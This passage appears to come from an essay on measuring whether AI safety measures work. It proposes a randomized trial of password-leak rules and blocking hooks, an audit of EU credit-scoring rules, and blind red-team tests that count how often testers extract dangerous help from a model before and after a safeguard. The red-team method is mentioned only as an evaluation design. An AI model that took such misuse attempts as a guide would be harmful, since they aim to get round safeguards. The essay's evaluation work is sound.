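Researchers could recruit projects that have no rule about passwords and randomly divide them into three groups. One would carry on as before, one would add a written instruction never to publish a password, and one would add the instruction and a hook that blocks the attempt. An automated search would then count leaked passwords over six months. Suppose 4 percent of projects normally have a leak and the instruction halves that. The number of projects needed in each group is roughly

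16 × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,160

where 0.03 is the average rate for the two groups and 0.02 is the difference between them. The whole trial would need about 3,500 projects, well under half the number that Gao and colleagues collected. It would also show how much the hook adds to the written rule.

Testing a general principle would be much harder. If researchers gave teams a privacy principle instead, perhaps only one team in ten would add the instruction because of it. The share of projects with a leak would then fall from 4 percent to 3.8 percent, and each group would need about 150,000 projects to detect the difference. It makes more sense to test separately whether the principle leads teams to adopt a safeguard and whether the safeguard prevents harm.

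*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* takes a useful step towards the second test. It proposes checkpoints that a model must pass at each stage of development and a preregistered evaluation, with criteria for success fixed before the results come in. The evaluation has no results yet. To meet the third measure, the evaluation would have to track what happens to people after a model's release, as well as whether the checkpoints stop a faulty model.

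The indirect route needs a different design, because researchers can't assign laws at random. The EU's postponed rules offer an opportunity. Duties for credit scoring start on 2 December 2027, so researchers could send matched loan applications to lenders inside and outside the EU before and after that date. Suppose lenders in both places wrongly reject 12 percent of qualified minority applicants beforehand. A year later the figure is 8 percent in the EU and 11 percent elsewhere. The estimated effect of the law is then

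(12 − 8) − (12 − 11) = 3 percentage points

This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Systems already on the market can stay there without meeting the new duties, which would make the early effect look smaller. Researchers also have to collect the first set of results before the rules begin, which leaves them about a year.

Counting harms won't work for the catastrophes that preventive safety aims to prevent. The best substitute is probably for independent testers to make the same attempts to get dangerous help from each new model, without telling the developer what they will try. If they succeed in 30 of 100 attempts before a company adopts a safeguard and in 5 afterwards, the safeguard has made misuse harder. This wouldn't show how many attacks it prevented, partly because attackers might use another company's model instead.
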